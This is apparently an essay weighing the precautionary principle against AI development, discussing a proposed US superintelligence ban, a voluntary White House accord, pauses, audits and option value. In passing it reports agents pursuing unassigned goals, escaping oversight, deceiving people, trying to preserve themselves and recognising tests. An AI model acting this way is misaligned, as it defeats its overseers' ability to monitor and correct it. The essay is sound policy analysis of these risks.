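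For example, long trials of a new drug protect patients from side effects, but other patients die while they wait for it. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Sunstein also discusses a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water. Under the existing limit, arsenic might have killed over 100 people a year in the worst case. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Regulation that makes people poorer may also make them less healthy. If every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to one death, which is a low-end estimate, the stricter limit could kill almost 30 people a year.

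Applied to AI, the strong version forbids both building superintelligence and banning it. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the argument for a ban merely because a catastrophe is possible, much as Manson's does, but it doesn't support leaving the companies alone.

### Are the two risks really equal?

Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the version of the principle that Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall found that the objection tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and in the best-known historical cases the risks were far from equal.

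The first half of this reply is a little unfair to Sunstein, who does require a threat to have some scientific plausibility, though very little. It also helps less with AI than with arsenic, because people on both sides of the AI dispute fear extinction, so counting only severe threats can't settle it. The reply has to depend on its second half, the claim that one of the two threats has better evidence behind it.

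Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, suggest that regulators say how much evidence is enough, or ignore risks below some very small probability. They imagine a food colouring that gives people a one in ten billion billion lifetime chance of cancer. Banning it would be absurd, and a sensible precautionary principle wouldn't require it.

A threshold does exclude far-fetched stories about AI, but what else it excludes depends heavily on where people set it. At 0.1%, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI would count, but not their estimates for engineered pandemics or nuclear war. That would help anyone arguing for a ban, but it's hard to see any other reason to choose that number. With Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics would be well above the threshold.

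The philosopher Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* why no threshold can solve the problem by itself. If the harms of the precaution also pass the threshold, the principle again supports both taking the precaution and rejecting it.

Steel rejects two other solutions. One is to consider only the danger a precaution is meant to prevent. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection could then ignore the chance that the drugs will breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm. The other is to say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But a government that bans something is acting, so it would be causing the harm that results from the ban. If he's right, people who want to ban superintelligence can't dismiss the deaths a ban might cause as merely missed benefits.

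### Steel's conditions

Steel lets people adjust all three parts that Manson found in the principle: the harm, the standard of evidence and the remedy. The precaution has to be proportionate to the threat, which for Steel involves two conditions:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that can be consistently recommended, people should prefer the less costly.

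He also keeps the idea behind the Rio Declaration, that uncertainty should not be a reason to do nothing about serious threats. To apply all this, people first choose a safety target, then the lowest standard of evidence that doesn't lead to contradictions.

Suppose we want to avoid an existential catastrophe. If a bare possibility counts as enough evidence, no policy on AI is consistent, for the reasons Sunstein gives. So we need a higher standard, such as counting a threat only if someone can explain how it would happen and researchers have observed at least some of the steps.

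Unrestricted development is then hard to justify as a precaution against pandemics or stagnation. OpenAI's agents have already pursued goals nobody gave them and escaped oversight for a while, so the threat of loss of control meets the standard. A critic can reasonably object that only the later steps matter and nobody has observed them, but the critic must then demand the same evidence for the threats that AI is supposed to prevent.

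A permanent ban in one country would probably fail too. A less careful rival could build the same kind of system, and the evidence that justified the ban would also be a reason not to let that rival build it alone. A permanent worldwide ban would avoid this problem, but it would expose humanity to man-made dangers for centuries, and inspectors would need ever more intrusive powers as computing got cheaper. Some steps toward these threats have also been observed already. Scientists can engineer pathogens, and emergency surveillance has continued after emergencies ended.

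A worldwide pause of a few years does best. Ord's estimates imply that each year of waiting carries an existential risk of only about 0.07% from other causes, and inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. If important countries cheated, though, the pause would have the same problem as a ban in one country.

To be efficient, the pause should be no longer or broader than the target requires, and it would be unjustified if independent testing alone could meet the target. The quality of the tests is therefore very important, and one reason to doubt it is that some models recognise when they are being tested.

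The verdict also depends on which harm we want to prevent. Suppose it is any avoidable loss of a hundred million lives. About 62 million people die every year, so a pause of several years might cause a loss of that size if superintelligence could cure most diseases. AI can already design proteins that attach to their targets, which a critic could call an observed step towards such cures. The principle would then recommend both pausing and not pausing, and we'd have to raise the standard of evidence again. Steel's conditions are useful because they require people to judge both threats by the same standard, but people still have to argue about what it should be.

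### Ignored warnings and excessive precautions

Steel also makes a historical argument for precaution. He says that if people keep making the same kind of serious mistake, they should look for a way to correct it. To find out whether delay or excessive precaution is the more common mistake, he compared two groups of cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In cases like asbestos, people repeatedly put off responding to a warning, and serious, lasting harm followed. In many of the cases that critics call excessive precaution, governments had introduced no regulation at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly narrow, did little damage and were fairly easy to reverse. One example was a warning label on American products that contained saccharin, an artificial sweetener.

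Steel thinks the pattern has political causes. Delay is more likely than precaution when an influential group would gain in the short term and the harm is uncertain, distant or both. This describes AI well, because a few powerful companies earn money from it now, while a catastrophe is uncertain and would affect everybody.

But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, doctors can count the people asbestos made ill, but nobody can identify the people who died because a cure came ten years late, so a list of known mistakes will tend to include too few cases of excessive caution. Second, the early warnings about asbestos were based on workers who were already sick. Nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, so a sceptic could compare the warnings about extinction to the failed predictions about overpopulation.

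Sunstein would add that people overreact to dangers that are unfamiliar and easy to picture. Coxon's post about AI killing everyone got 150 million views, which makes it harder to say that the public is ignoring the warning, though it doesn't show that people overreacted.

A label on diet drinks also costs almost nothing, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence might mean giving up a great deal. I think the history supports measures that give up little and that governments can easily withdraw, such as audits and perhaps a short pause, much better than it supports a permanent ban. The history may also understate the case for acting early, because nobody could learn from the damage and change the rules after extinction, as slow regulators could with asbestos.

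### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who can't assign probabilities. Under *maximin*, you choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, you ask how far each policy could fall short of the best choice you could have made, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The scores in this table are invented. Extinction scores 0, safe advanced AI without any delay scores 100, and a decent future without advanced AI scores 40. The pause lasts a fixed number of years, and people then build the AI regardless of what they have learned.

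| Policy | AI is already safe | A pause would make it safe | Nothing would make it safe | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Fixed pause | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Maximin favours the ban, because only the ban rules out extinction in all three situations. Minimax regret favours the pause, because if AI is already safe, the ban wastes 60 points and the pause only five. Hansson thinks maximin expresses precaution better, since the point of precaution is to avoid the worst outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

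The symmetry objection applies to both rules in their simple form, because one more imagined disaster can change the answer, just as it can with arguments from mere possibility. Suppose we add a situation in which AI is already safe and humanity will die of something else without it. The ban now also has a worst case of 0, so maximin can't choose between the three policies. Minimax regret still favours the pause if the disaster strikes after the pause ends, but if it strikes during the pause, the largest regret for pausing rises to 100 and the rule favours unrestricted development.

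The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin partly for this reason. He would use it only if probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee. AI arguably meets the first three conditions. But people who hope that superintelligence will cure their cancer or stop ageing care a lot about those gains, so the last condition fails for them. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions describe easy cases in which many other rules would give the same answer.

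The fixed pause in the table is flawed because people ignore what they learn during it. If they instead extended the pause until they had good evidence that the AI was safe, it would score 95, 95 and 40, which is at least as good as the ban in all three situations.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why such flexibility has a value of its own, now called *option value*. If you're unsure what will happen, expect to learn more, and are considering something irreversible, it's worth giving something up to keep your options open. For example, you can put off cutting down a rainforest until next year, but you can't get it back once it's gone.

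We can use the table's scores to estimate what this might be worth. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is already safe and a 20% chance that nothing would make it safe. Building it now has an expected score of 80, while a fixed pause has a score of 76 because it only delays the same outcome. But if perfect tests during the pause revealed which situation we were in, people would build the safe AI and reject the dangerous one, and the expected score would be (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 40), or 84.

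So a pause without research has no option value. Even with perfect tests, a pause would be worthwhile here only if the risk were above about 11%, and with worse tests the risk would have to be higher. Bostrom's late pause relies on similar reasoning, because he expects people to learn most once they have the real system to study.

### What people can undo

If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, people can end it. They will have lost some years, but the research will still exist and the chips will be cheaper. Nobody can reverse extinction or a permanent takeover. Even a superintelligence that hadn't yet harmed anyone might be impossible to withdraw if people had already downloaded copies of it. Irreversibility is the main reason to treat a fatal launch as a much worse mistake than five years of unnecessary caution.

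Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, answers a formal argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that precaution conflicts with reasonable rules of choice. One of Peterson's premises is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly offset an increase in the chance of a worse but non-fatal one. Boyer-Kassem replies that fatal outcomes, which are typically irreversible, are of a different kind, so ordinary gains and losses can't balance them. If we apply this to AI, no amount of extra wealth would justify a risk of extinction.

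This seems too strong to me, since people accept small risks of death every day to get somewhere faster. It also favours a pause less clearly than it first appears to, because Boyer-Kassem's examples of irreversible outcomes include human deaths, and AI might have saved some of the people who die during a pause.

We can at least estimate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to make up for the deaths it allows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence would quickly prevent half of all deaths. A year's delay would then mean about 6 million more deaths on average. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points would save about as many lives. On Bostrom's much more hopeful assumptions about longevity, a year's delay would have to cut a 20% risk by about 0.6 percentage points. Neither reduction seems impossible for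 a year of serious safety work, but a pause without such work would allow the deaths without reducing the risk.

A pause may also be harder to end than to begin. People will blame a regulator who approves a dangerous system, but few will blame one who holds back a cure for another year. That gives regulators a reason to keep asking for more evidence, and a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Legislators could set an expiry date, so that the pause ends unless they vote to renew it. But companies might then just wait for the date, and the pause might lapse before researchers had solved the problem.

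### Bengio's alternative and the case for resilience

Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues explicitly appealed to the precautionary principle. They argued that companies are racing to build agents that pursue goals autonomously, that experiments have already shown agents deceiving people and trying to preserve themselves, and that people could irreversibly lose control of more capable agents.

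Instead of a plain ban, they want developers to work on what they call Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict things but wouldn't act on the world or have goals of its own. It could help with research and check the actions of other AI systems. This is a good answer to Sunstein, because a precaution that preserves most of the benefits creates fewer new risks. It is much less certain that the plan would work. Companies want agents because agents do the work, and somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to tools. It might also explain to a terrorist how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

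In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself.

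They favour many measures that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, including early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and help for defenders who want to use AI. But they acknowledge that some policies could help or hurt depending on how AI develops. Releasing open models, for example, encourages competition and gives defenders better tools, but it would make a superintelligence harder to control.

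Resilience is a good strategy against harms that people survive. A hospital that keeps backups can recover from a cyberattack, and better ventilation slows any airborne virus. Resilience is much less useful against an AI that has already taken power, because by then there may be nobody left able to recover. Bengio is therefore right that some risks call for prevention. How much prevention is justified depends on how likely those risks are, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anybody can say.

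### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines two of the policies in the table. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

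The sponsors have had trouble deciding what to ban. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AI no better than a skilled human. When they introduced the bill, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The change gives some support to Kaplan's complaint that nobody can draw the line.

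Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have. The bill bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of these are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers, and the sponsors themselves say that today's models can do both. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

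This is a serious problem with the drafting. "Could lead to" is the wording of a mere possibility argument, though the list of six traits narrows it. The sponsors do mean to stop some existing abilities. Casar says the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But Steel's efficiency condition would require the sponsors to explain why a narrower measure, such as limits on how companies use AI in their own research, wouldn't be enough.

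Others object that the ban would cover only one country. RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes two responses to the early September announcement. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology policy think tank, said China is unlikely to stop if the United States does. Gary Marcus, an AI expert who has often criticised the industry, called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", though he found parts of the proposal defensible.

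Sanders agrees that avoiding the most dangerous AI will require cooperation with China. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he compares that cooperation to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements, but the ban wouldn't depend on them. A law that took effect only once other major countries had joined would address Castro's objection better, though it might never take effect. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they would support slowing down or pausing if others did too.

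The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar is also calling for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would come closer to addressing the step that most worries people like Hubinger, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the existing bill does not.

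### The White House accord

The Trump administration has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. They promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have independent board committees oversee all of this.

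The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to hold a first board review by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

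To be worthwhile, a pause needs evidence about whether the systems are safe, and audits could provide it. They would also divide the burden of proof. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed that people who want to regulate an activity offer some evidence of serious harm, and that people who profit from the activity supply information about it. This seems fair, because companies know far more about their models than anyone else does.

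The accord is a weak version of that idea. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore hire an auditor whose methods suit it, and the public may be unable to compare the results. The board committees are supposed to make sure companies fix problems, but the accord gives no one outside a company the power to stop a release. Even Kaplan's proposal that independent experts approve the more powerful systems goes further than this.

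### Measures that make sense either way

Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the threat they were meant to address turns out not to exist. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, can also reduce local pollution. To find similar policies for AI, we can imagine two people. Alice thinks humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century if people build advanced AI and a 0.5% chance if they don't. Bob puts the chances at 0.5% with AI and 4% without it.

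Alice and Bob should both want better defences against pandemics, such as wastewater monitoring and clean indoor air, which would help against the viruses Bob worries about and the AI-designed ones Alice fears. Both should want companies to check DNA orders and fix insecure software. They should also agree on using existing AI for medical research, since this brings some of the benefits Bob is waiting for without requiring a superintelligence.

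Safety research also appeals to both. Alice wants it because it lowers the risk, and Bob wants it because it shortens the wait until people can safely use the technology he thinks humanity needs. Good audits and compulsory incident reports could help both too, since they might reveal a danger before it is too late, and a company with a convincing safety record would have a much better case against a ban. METR could not determine how training produced the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and even someone who expects AI to go well has reason to want to know.

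Preparing for a pause is more controversial. Governments could agree now on how inspectors would check large data centres, which test results would start a pause, and which would end it. They could then stop later without committing to stop now. Bob might accept that, because a planned pause with an end date is less likely to become permanent than one that frightened politicians improvise after a disaster. Thiel presumably wouldn't, since he fears what governments would do with the inspections.

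Alice and Bob will still disagree about whether to start a pause today. If the shared measures cut Alice's 10% risk by a tenth, she still faces a 9% risk and has good reason to want a pause, whereas Bob would think a pause prolongs the greater danger. But they can say in advance what would change their minds. A rogue deployment that survived for weeks inside an AI company should worry Bob. Several years of good results from tests that models can't recognise as tests should reassure Alice, as long as the models had become much more capable over that time.
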